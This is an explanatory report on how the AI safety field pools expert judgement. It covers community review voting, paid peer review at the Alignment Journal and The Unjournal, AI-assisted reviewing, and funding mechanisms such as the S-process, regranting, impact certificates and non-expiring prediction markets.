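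In LessWrong's yearly review, which starts each December, members nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous calendar year. By then they have had at least eleven months to see which ideas proved useful. The review has used forms of quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same post takes more points than the last. In the simplest version, *n* votes take *n*² points, so a member with 100 points could give ten votes to one post or five votes to each of four. Members can therefore show how strongly they feel about a post, but they use up their points quickly if they concentrate their votes on it. The votes can't be checked against a ground truth, so the results show which posts members still value, not which ones are right.

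Critics mostly object to who votes. When members discussed a similar review for the Alignment Forum, critics pointed out that few researchers from the leading university and company teams took part in it. They also saw the field as split between a camp close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its theoretical work, and a camp of nearly everyone else. Neither camp expected the other's work to be very useful. One camp's ratings would therefore be a poor measure of the value of the other's work, but newcomers might mistake them for the view of the whole field.

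More voters would not solve this. Suppose 80% of voters belong to one camp and 20% to another, and every voter gives 2 points to good posts from their own camp and none to those from the other. A good post from the larger camp then averages 1.6 points and an equally good one from the smaller camp 0.4, however many people vote.

Defenders replied that a community can reasonably rank work by its own standards, as long as it says whose ranking it is. Another suggestion was to give each major organisation an equal block of votes. Critics doubted this would help, because most researchers at those organisations would consider the review a waste of time, and the one or two who took part would control their organisation's whole block.

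### How the Alignment Journal reviews a paper

*The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) announced in October that it was open for submissions. It relies on a few chosen experts instead of a crowd. Authors must first post their paper as a public preprint under their own names. An editor can reject the paper at once or send it for review. If it goes to review, the journal lists it on its website and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Editors judge volunteers by their expertise, and plan to invite at most one reviewer suggested by the authors. Reviewers are anonymous while they discuss the paper with its authors, but the journal plans to publish their names if it accepts the paper.

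Editors at the Alignment Journal make decisions without a formula, as at most journals. The eight senior editors will decide by consensus until the journal adopts formal rules, and the full board hears appeals. In October, the journal's home page listed four papers under review, with two or three places for reviewers on each. Reviewers had taken three of the nine places. The Norwegian grant data showed that two or three ordinary reviews are too few for a dependable decision, so the journal will need much better reviews.

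To be accepted by the journal, a paper has to be correct, offer insight into how intelligent systems work, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. The last criterion would allow the journal to accept a paper that one camp values highly and another dismisses, which might be rejected if both camps' scores were averaged.

The journal's editors will normally reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of AI systems' abilities that make no theoretical or conceptual advance. They are also unlikely to review work on AI governance or security engineering. Replications are outside the initial scope, though one organiser told Alignment Journal readers that there was a strong argument for them. A funder therefore couldn't use the journal to compare theoretical work with most practical work on current systems.

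### What reviewers earn

In spring 2026, the organisers published a draft pay scale. The base payment would be $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would earn another $100 for each week they finished before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a summary for readers. The table shows two payments for a 20-page paper.

| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary |
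|---|---|---|
| Base payment | $500 | $500 |
| Quality bonus | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable, since they estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. By October, the Alignment Journal promised on its home page to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and to provide a review summary with every paper. The page gave no amounts and did not mention a quality bonus, so reviewers may now receive different amounts from those in the draft.

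The organisers had already tried a simpler scheme at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the summary. Each paper cost about $850, for an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus one summary. The $300 average implies that about half the reviews counted as excellent, if all were at least useful.

First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The organisers suggest payment should perhaps depend on the whole exchange, though they concede conference deadlines could also explain the slower responses. When they described the trial in April 2026, they had not yet issued the payments or surveyed participants. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, so it can't show whether payment improved anything.

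Better evidence comes from a trial by Cotton and colleagues, in which a medical journal offered some reviewers $250. According to the science blog NeuroDojo (2025), the review completion rate was 8% higher for paid reviewers, who also finished a day earlier on average. Quality did not noticeably change, but editors had graded only about two thirds of the reviews. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying three reviewers for each of 1,000 submissions a year would cost a journal $750,000. The trial did not test extra pay for quality, the largest bonus in the Alignment Journal's draft.

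### Review summaries and AI tools

Readers can infer very little of what the reviewers learned from a decision to accept a paper. The journal therefore asks one reviewer to describe the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers in a few paragraphs. At ODYSSEY, a paper on how AI abilities grow with scale reported that general abilities emerge abruptly at a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, added that nothing in the paper's mathematical model learns, and that it was still unclear which parameter values were realistic. Someone who read only the abstract could easily miss both points.

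The summaries are a limited form of aggregation. One person writes each one, and the organisers acknowledge that this person may simply repeat their own report. Authors can withdraw a paper if they can't accept the wording, which could pressure reviewers to soften criticism, although the organisers saw very little conflict at ODYSSEY. Rejected papers get no summary, so readers never learn why reviewers turned them down.

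The Alignment Journal's organisers also plan to use AI to find errors that editors can check and to suggest reviewers from neighbouring fields. They may buy AI-written reports on submissions, but expect to show these to reviewers only after the reviewers have submitted their own. As in a Delphi group, each reviewer records a first judgement before others can influence it. These judgements may still not be independent, because the organisers intend to let reviewers use AI, and several may consult the same model.

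The evidence for such tools is encouraging, but most of it is about the reviews rather than the decisions. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI-written review without a score, for under $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including spotting technical errors. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance, which are hard for a journal of theoretical work to judge.

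At ICLR 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and sent reviewers private suggestions, such as to make vague comments more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This supports the journal's idea of offering reviewers similar feedback.

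### The Unjournal's public ratings

The Unjournal, a nonprofit led by the economist David Reinstein, pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes their reports and ratings. It doesn't accept or reject papers. Evaluators can sign or stay anonymous. The Unjournal's *For prospective evaluators* lists the basic payment for prompt work as $200 for beginners and $300 to $400 for people with good experience of public reviewing. The organisation aims for an average of $450 including prizes.

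Usually two evaluators rate each paper on seven criteria. A rating of 70 means the paper is better than 70% of the serious research in the same area that the evaluator has come across in the past three years. Evaluators also give a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. They say what tier of journal, from 0 to 5, the paper deserves and predict the tier where it will appear.

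Only that last prediction will be checked against a real outcome. If it is accurate, that would show that evaluators can anticipate what journals will do, not that the paper is sound.

A reader can average the two ratings or look at each separately. The Unjournal's *Aggregation of evaluators judgments (modeling)* considers the more elaborate formulas that the repliCATS team tested, but notes that many of the successful ones give more weight to people with good track records. The Unjournal has no track records for its evaluators, and it can't assume that results from yes-or-no forecasts will carry over to ratings of quality.

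### How far evaluators agree

Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, analysed 95 evaluations of 49 papers. The first column of figures in the table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between evaluators that is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The second column shows how often one evaluator's best estimate fell inside the other's 90% range.

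| What evaluators rated | Alpha | Estimate inside the other's range |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.54 | 56% |
| Overall quality | 0.52 | 65% |
| Journal tier it will reach | 0.41 | 61% |
| Real-world relevance | 0.40 | 55% |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.34 | 54% |
| Journal tier it deserves | 0.32 | 49% |
| Logic and communication | 0.31 | 53% |
| Contribution to knowledge and practice | 0.19 | 51% |
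| Openness and replicability | 0.03 | 39% |

Evaluators agreed much more about a paper's methods than about its contribution. In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, Krummel (2026) found a similar pattern in 162 reviews of scientific manuscripts, where scores for quality were more consistent than scores for impact. Separate ratings are useful because a single overall score would hide which part of the judgement is less reliable. A funder probably cares most about the contribution, on which evaluators agreed little.

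The ranges also seem too narrow. If both evaluators were estimating the same quantity, with independent errors of the same typical size and accurate 90% ranges, each estimate would fall inside the other's range about 75% of the time, but the highest figure in the table is 65%. Reinstein points out that evaluators have different expertise and that a paper's true percentile may differ between subfields, so some of the gap may be due to evaluators' different standards.

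The agreement on overall quality may partly reflect differences between fields. Alpha was −0.01 for the 12 global health papers and −0.28 for the nine on development economics and governance, so evaluators in the two largest groups did not agree on which papers were better. Alpha was 0.22 for the four papers on catastrophic risks, the long-term future and forecasting, the category closest to AI safety. Four papers are too few to show how reliable such ratings would be for safety research.

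On average, evaluators thought papers deserved a tier of 3.85 and predicted they would reach 3.88, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.63). These data don't support the claim in Reinstein's summary that evaluators thought papers deserved a higher tier than they would reach. The update does not yet compare the predictions with where papers were published.

### Comparing AI and human evaluations

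Two evaluators per paper is a small crowd, and a language model could cheaply add a third assessment. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) planned to have GPT-5 Pro rate 59 papers on the same criteria as The Unjournal's evaluators. Because the published evaluations may have been in the model's training data, they also planned a second phase using papers whose evaluations were not yet public.

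The Alignment Journal's organisers report preliminary results from this project, covering five models and about 33 to 45 papers. The overall ratings of the strongest models, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings did with each other. These correlations are very uncertain because the samples are small; with 40 papers, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.7.

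Matching human agreement also doesn't show that the models are right, because they could share the evaluators' prejudices, such as a preference for famous authors. Reinstein and colleagues cite a test of four older models that favoured authors from elite institutions. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to test them on papers whose reviews they haven't seen.

### An evaluation of an AI safety survey

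The Unjournal has evaluated at least one AI safety study, a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues that found broad agreement among experts about what AI companies should do to reduce risks. Both evaluators rated the survey highly but questioned how much its results showed (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*).

More than 40% of the respondents worked at companies building advanced AI, and some of the practices in the survey came from what those companies already did or planned to do, so it was unsurprising that their staff agreed with them. The statements were also easy to accept in principle. One evaluator asked whether respondents would still support outside audits that significantly delayed a product. Another doubted that the results could show that companies needed to improve their risk management.

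In this case, the written reports were more informative than the high ratings because they included these objections, which affect what a policymaker can conclude from the survey.

The Unjournal covers AI governance but has done little on technical safety. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), staff considered a faster and lighter process for governance papers, and asked whether to take on more technical work without duplicating the Alignment Journal. Staff and volunteers help choose which papers to evaluate. The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation* lets people rate a paper's priority before they see scores from AI models or other people, so their first judgement is independent.

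### Objections and the organisers' replies

AI safety is a small field, so a reviewer may well be the author's colleague, rival or friend. The Alignment Journal's editors hope that volunteering and AI suggestions will bring in reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. People with strong feelings about a paper may be the most likely to volunteer, but the organisers think this would probably cause less bias than letting authors suggest reviewers. Readers complained that the journal's first announcement sounded as if it was meant for LessWrong insiders, and one organiser agreed to use more conventional language.

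Reputation can also influence the verdict, because authors must post a signed preprint and reviewers can easily find out who wrote a paper. The organisers expect reviewers who sign their summaries to take more care, but nobody sees the names of reviewers who cause a paper to be rejected. The organisers acknowledge this risk and say they may revise the policy. Complaints about editors can go to an advisory board member who has agreed to act as ombudsman.

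Funding creates other conflicts of interest. The journal's first-year funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When a reader asked about money from AI companies, one organiser said the journal would consider personal donations from those companies' current or former employees, and hoped for many different funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also granted The Unjournal $565,000, according to the EA Forum's page on that project, and Reinstein co-wrote the journal's launch announcement, so the two projects' support for paid review is not independent.

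Reviewers may also dispute how much they are owed. Under the draft scale, an "excellent" grade on a 20-page paper was worth an extra $500. The organisers worried that editors might favour friends or that reviewers might think positive reviews paid better, and promised to change or drop the payments if these caused harm. They planned to offer a charity donation instead to reviewers whose employers or visas forbid payment. The Journal of Finance's *JF Referee Honorarium Policy* limits disputes by offering a fixed $250 and letting the editor alone decide whether a report is prompt and good enough.

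The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* argues that unpaid reviewers have biases too. They may want to please an editor, win citations for their own work or hold back a rival. Payment should make these motives relatively less important, which is plausible, but neither the ODYSSEY trial nor the medical journal's experiment tested it.

The Alignment Journal's founders admitted in their first announcement that the project could fail, for example by becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status. They promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. To learn whether its decisions depend on who reviews a paper, the journal would also need to send some papers to two separate sets of reviewers and editors, as NeurIPS did. At $3,000 a paper, reviewing 20 papers a second time would cost $60,000 and give only a rough estimate. If the two sets disagreed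 on five of the 20, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 9% to 49%.

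## What has been proposed for funding AI safety research by pooled judgement?

A funder has to turn its judges' opinions into amounts of money, whereas a journal only has to accept or reject a paper. Some AI safety funders let several judges each direct part of a budget, and a few have tried paying for projects after seeing the results. In a life-science pilot, reviewers tried forecasting the outcomes of proposals. Markets in contracts that never expire have been proposed for questions that no single event will settle, but they have not been tried.

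### Averaging scores or dividing the budget

Suppose three judges have $300,000 to spend on five projects that need $100,000 each. They score every project out of 10.

| Project | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4.7 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 |

If the funder averages the scores, C, D and E get the money. If each judge spends $100,000 on a favourite, A, B and D get it.

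Averaging is safer when very high scores are mostly mistakes. If a single score has a reliability of 0.25, as in the Norwegian grant data, a project that one judge rates two standard deviations above average is typically only one standard deviation above average in the quality that judges agree on. Dividing the budget among judges makes more sense when they know different things, or when a few exceptional projects produce most of the value and their average scores from a panel would be too low to get them funded.

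### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has run the largest test of dividing a budget in AI safety. The fund says it has organised about $152 million in gifts and grants since 2019. About 86% of the money it recommended in 2025 went to AI projects, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025).

Its judges, called recommenders, state how much value each further dollar would add to a project instead of giving scores, and a program works out how they would spend a budget. Suppose a judge thinks the first dollar to project X is worth 10 points, and that the value of further dollars falls steadily to zero at $200,000. For project Y, the value starts at 6 points and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. With $150,000 to spend, the program gives X $100,000 and Y $50,000, because the next dollar is then worth 5 points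 in either project. If another judge has already given X $80,000, the program adds only about $43,000 to X and gives Y about $107,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that the program simulates the judges taking turns to spend money. The judges see the results, vote on which topics to discuss, and revise their valuations until the last meeting. Donors state how much they value deferring to each judge, and can adjust the final amounts.

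The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve judges in 2025, with six in the Main Track and three each in tracks concerned with freedom and fairness (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). The fund also added a simulated judge, which used the average of the other judges' valuations. The table shows how much four AI organisations received from each source.

| Organisation | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Simulated average judge |
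|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

The average judge gave nothing to 57 of the 88 listed recipients, but the panel as a whole didn't necessarily think those projects worthless. Once the Freedom Track had given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1.6 million, another dollar there may have seemed less useful than a dollar elsewhere. The average judge also directed only about a tenth of the $34.33 million, so the table can't show how it would have spent the whole budget.

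The fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one judge is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. The list includes a recommendation of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two judges publicly opposed it.

The donor's trust in each judge also has a large effect on where the money goes. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2–4 million each, but the three Freedom judges directed $13.99 million and the three Fairness judges $1.8 million. Tallinn's settings probably explain much of the gap, so the S-process pools the judges' knowledge, but one person decides how much weight each judge gets.

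Applicants have a reason to overstate how much money they could use. In the example, if project X's applicants persuade the judge that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, the value of each further dollar falls half as fast, and X gets the whole $150,000. A judge can also game the process by hiding enthusiasm for a project that someone else is sure to fund, which leaves more money for the judge's other favourites.

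A round of the process lasts six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. To limit the number of applications, the fund normally requires a project to have a smaller "speculation grant", approved by an individual grantmaker, before the judges consider it. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $14–28 million in its main round, again with twelve judges, and $6–12 million in rounds on other themes. The fund also tries to get more use out of the judges' work by listing, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), projects that other donors could support beyond what Tallinn gave.

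This shows that a funder can run the S-process at scale. To learn whether it picks better projects than averaging, the fund would have to run both methods on the same applications and compare the results years later.

### Projects that divide reviewers

A funder could also keep ordinary scores and add a bonus for disagreement, on the theory that radical projects divide reviewers. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of the US National Institutes of Health, tested whether biomedical scientists would want this. Two evaluators of the study, whose comments appear in The Unjournal's *Claim identification & assessment*, report that the scientists preferred to fund proposals with more varied scores, and that a tighter budget weakened this preference. The average score still mattered two to nine times as much as the spread.

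The study shows scientists' preferences but doesn't show which projects succeed. One evaluator points out that it assumed disagreement identifies more radical research. Risk-averse scientists also preferred varied scores more strongly, which is odd if people like disagreement because they like risk.

Reviewers can disagree about a proposal because it is radical, because it is badly written or, as sometimes happened in TASTE, because one of them misread it. A funder who wants to reward disagreement should therefore let reviewers clear up misunderstandings first. "Golden tickets", which let one reviewer guarantee funding for a project, back strong individual convictions more directly.

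### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets and lets them choose grants without a panel's approval. This is the extreme case of dividing the budget, because nobody combines the judgements. Manifund, a nonprofit with a public funding website, began regranting in 2023 after seeing the FTX Future Fund do it. In 2024 it allocated about $1.6 million to six AI safety experts, including Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger, according to Manifund (2024).

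Regranting is quick, and an expert can back a project that colleagues would reject. But a project's chances of funding depend on reaching a regrantor who likes it, and nobody else has to check the regrantor's reasoning.

Manifund also tried a tiny version, giving 24 volunteers $500 each to allocate. They left detailed comments and helped to allocate about $17,000. Most projects needed more than $500, so the volunteers had to coordinate, which they often struggled to do. After reading one volunteer's comments, a donor gave that volunteer another $5,000 to allocate. Funders can find promising judges this way without waiting for a track record.

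### Paying for results afterwards

With an impact certificate, investors pay for a project at the start in return for a share of any later reward, and a larger funder decides afterwards what the results were worth. The larger funder waits because it is often easier to see that a project succeeded than to predict that it will.

Suppose a project needs $20,000 and raises it by selling investors half of its certificate. If the project succeeds, a funder pays $60,000 for the whole certificate, and the investors get $30,000 to give to charity. If it fails, they get nothing. Investing makes sense only if they think the project has at least a two-in-three chance of success, so their decision to invest is a forecast.

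Investors forecast the funder's verdict, which may not match the project's real value. Sempere's six judges still disagreed widely about AI safety grants that were four years old, so a reward could depend heavily on who sets it. Investors also can't lose more than their stake, so if a project has a small chance of doing great good and an equal chance of doing greater harm, they share in any reward but don't pay for any damage. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where research can also help make AI more dangerous.

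Manifund has tried certificates several times. It offered them to entrants in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition, but received few submissions, none of them from winners. It then ran a market alongside the 2024 grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten. The programme's judges first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Manifund (2024) advertised more than 50 others to investors, on subjects from AI alignment to "chicken law". Five funders had agreed to reward successful projects a year later. Investors funded 12 projects, for about $50,000 in total. This was a hard test because most of the best projects had already received direct grants.

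In a third trial, the prediction market company Manifold paid $16,000 to 12 projects for its users. The best ones had received no money from investors, so a simple prize would have worked as well. An automated market maker let people trade shares at any time, but they couldn't bet against a project unless they already owned part of it, and shares became overpriced. The judges got tired. Fewer took part each month, and the final evaluations were a month late. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors.

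By spring 2024, Manifund had found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. The trials mixed AI with other subjects and involved little money, so they can't show how certificates would work in a large market for AI safety projects. Later, in *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund concludes that small markets aren't worth the complication, but still calls impact markets the best system it knows for coordinating philanthropy at scale. It suggests that founders could get many of the benefits by starting ordinary companies. Small funders would buy shares, and large funders would pay the company a prize for good work. Much AI safety work happens in nonprofits, which can't sell shares, so Manifund plans demonstrations with pretend money first.

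### Forecasts in place of scores

Grant reviewers usually combine feasibility and importance in their heads when they give an overall score. In 2021, Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan proposed separating the two. Reviewers name a project's main expected outcome, estimate the probability of achieving it, and rate how valuable it would be. They can add a secondary outcome. The project's score is its expected value:

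expected value = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂,

where *p* is the probability of an outcome and *u* is its value.

The Federation of American Scientists adapted this method in 2023 for a pilot with the forecasting platform Metaculus. Participants judged life sciences proposals for focused research organisations, a type of nonprofit. They rated impact from 1 to 10 on a scale where each step doubles the impact, because a few research projects have far more influence than the rest.

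The scale can change which project wins. The last column of the table counts a score of 5 as an impact of 1 and a score of 8 as an impact of 8.

| Project | Chance of success | Impact score | Chance × score | Chance × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Ambitious | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

It can also prevent one hostile review from getting a proposal rejected. Suppose four reviewers all give an impact score of 5, which makes the average impact 1. If one of them changes their score to 1, the average falls only to 0.77. If that reviewer changes it to 9 instead, the average rises to 4.75. A single enthusiast therefore has much more influence than a single critic, and the funder has to trust that reviewers don't give high scores lightly.

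The Federation also planned to compare the forecasts with what happened, to encourage accuracy and to measure whether panels are too negative. Measuring this is difficult because a funder normally sees outcomes only for the projects it funds. Those are disproportionately projects that reviewers overrated, so even an unbiased panel would look too optimistic.

A funder of AI safety research could ask reviewers to estimate the chance that a team's method will catch at least 90% of the faults that testers plant in a model, then check those estimates against the result. The funder couldn't check estimates of how much the method would reduce the risk of a disaster, but the forecasts would still show which part of the judgement reviewers disagree about.

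### Lotteries among close candidates

A funder can learn more from forecasts by funding some projects at random, because it then also sees how projects that reviewers rated lower turn out. There is also a case for lotteries when two proposals have almost the same score, because the higher-scoring one is barely more likely to be better.

Suppose three reviewers' average score has a reliability of 0.50, and both quality and errors follow a normal distribution. If two proposals' scores are 0.2 standard deviations apart, the higher-scoring one is better only 56% of the time. A lottery would pick the better one 50% of the time, so it sacrifices little accuracy and spares the panel a debate. It also prevents favouritism in the closest decisions.

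The higher-scoring proposal is better 76% of the time at a gap of one standard deviation, and 92% of the time at a gap of two. A lottery among all applicants would ignore that information. The sensible design funds the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots for the rest. The boundaries would still be arbitrary, but a small scoring error would change an applicant's chances instead of deciding the outcome.

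Collecting more reviews of the close cases is better if the decision is important enough to justify the cost, but a dependable score could take far more reviewers than most funders can afford.

### Betting on open questions

Robin Hanson's original proposal for betting on science, called idea futures, would let people trade contracts on open scientific questions, a broader scope than that of replication markets. A researcher could buy contracts cheaply, do the research and profit if the results raised the price. Traders would in effect be paying for research that changes informed opinion.

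The market would have to be large to pay for much research. Suppose a team expects its experiment to raise a contract's price from $0.40 to $0.60. To cover the experiment's $100,000 cost, the team would need to buy 500,000 contracts for $200,000, even if its purchases didn't move the price.

Somebody also has to decide which side has won. Hanson suggested waiting until scientists converge on an answer, according to Klett's *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (2026). Klett objects that the consensus could be wrong, and that scientists would have to coordinate to declare it, which is especially hard in a young field such as AI safety. Waiting also costs traders interest. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in 15 years is worth only 48 cents today, unless the organiser invests the traders' stakes for them. Traders can sell earlier, but their buyers face the same problem.

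### Contracts that never expire

Klett's proposal, posted in November 2026, would avoid settling the large questions at all. One example is whether language models can generalise beyond the kind of data they learned from. Traders would buy and sell a contract on this idea indefinitely, alongside ordinary contracts on the results of single experiments. The two markets connect in five steps:

1. A researcher opens a market on an experiment, such as whether the AI model Qwen 4 has generalised its mathematical skills. The researcher states in advance which idea the result bears on, and in which direction.
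2. Other people trade on the result.
3. When the experiment is finished, the researcher trades on the answer before anyone else knows it.
4. The researcher has to take the profit as options on the idea contract. A positive result earns "calls", which gain value if the idea's price rises, and a negative one earns "puts", which gain if it falls.
5. The dealers who sell calls protect themselves by buying the idea contract, which pushes its price up. With puts, they sell it.

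If traders expect more positive results, they should also expect more of this buying, so they buy the idea contract now. Klett concludes that the contract's fair price reflects the expected direction of future evidence.

A surprising result earns the researcher a larger profit than a predictable one, so it also moves the price of the idea contract more, as it should. But how far the price moves also depends on how much money was in the experiment's market, so a popular but careless experiment could move it more than a careful one that few people traded on.

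The larger problem is that the idea contract never pays anything. Let *h* be the chance that a judge settles a contract within a year, *q* the average payment traders expect from the verdict, and *P′* the price they expect next year if it remains open. Ignoring interest, the fair price today is

*P* = *hq* + (1 − *h*)*P′*.

Suppose the price is $0.20, traders expect it to stay there, and one of them is sure that the idea is true. With a 5% yearly chance of a correct verdict, the contract is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.20 = $0.24 to that trader, who should buy. If *h* is zero, as in Klett's design, the formula becomes *P* = *P′*, and the contract is worth whatever other people will pay next year. New results can still move the price, but nothing fixes its level, so $0.80 is as sustainable as $0.20.

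Even the price movements may not last. Researchers who want cash have to sell their options, or exercise them and sell the contracts, and dealers no longer need a hedge once the option is gone. Those sales and the removal of the hedges can both reverse the original price movement.

Klett argues that careless work will not pay, because a researcher's options lose value if later experiments contradict the researcher's results. This should discourage errors that other teams don't share. But if every team uses the same flawed test, their positive results will support each other, and a trader who has spotted the flaw never gets paid for being right. The price therefore depends on what traders expect researchers to report and other traders to pay, and only indirectly on what is true. A small chance each year that a trusted evaluator settles the market would tie the price to something beyond these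 expectations, though traders would then be forecasting the evaluator's opinion.

### Insiders, manipulation and thin trading

Klett allows insider trading in order to pay for research. The money has to come from the people on the other side of the trade. Someone who offers contracts at $0.60 loses $0.40 on each one the researcher buys after seeing a positive result. Traders who know this may withdraw their offers before the experiment ends. Klett replies that they will still want to trade, because the result affects the price of the idea contract.

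A funder could pay for an automated market maker so that there is money to win. The market would then work like a research prize that is larger for surprising results. That would also give researchers a reason to produce surprising results, whether or not they are true. Having to take the profit as options should restrain them, but Klett's options can be exercised immediately, so a researcher could cash in before anyone repeats the experiment. A compulsory waiting period before exercise would help.

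An AI company might also manipulate the market by buying contracts on the claim that current safety methods work, hoping to reassure regulators. If the contracts will eventually be settled, traders who know the claim is false can bet against the company and collect its money. If the contracts never settle, those traders profit only if the price falls later, and a rich company can keep buying for years to hold the price up.

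Too few people may trade, as in Manifund's trials. Julian Bradshaw, commenting on Klett's post, suggests that AI forecasters could trade and read far more research than people can. This could make it much cheaper to run markets on hundreds of questions. An organiser could test the design cheaply by running non-expiring contracts on findings that other teams are already replicating, and checking whether the prices end up near the replication results.
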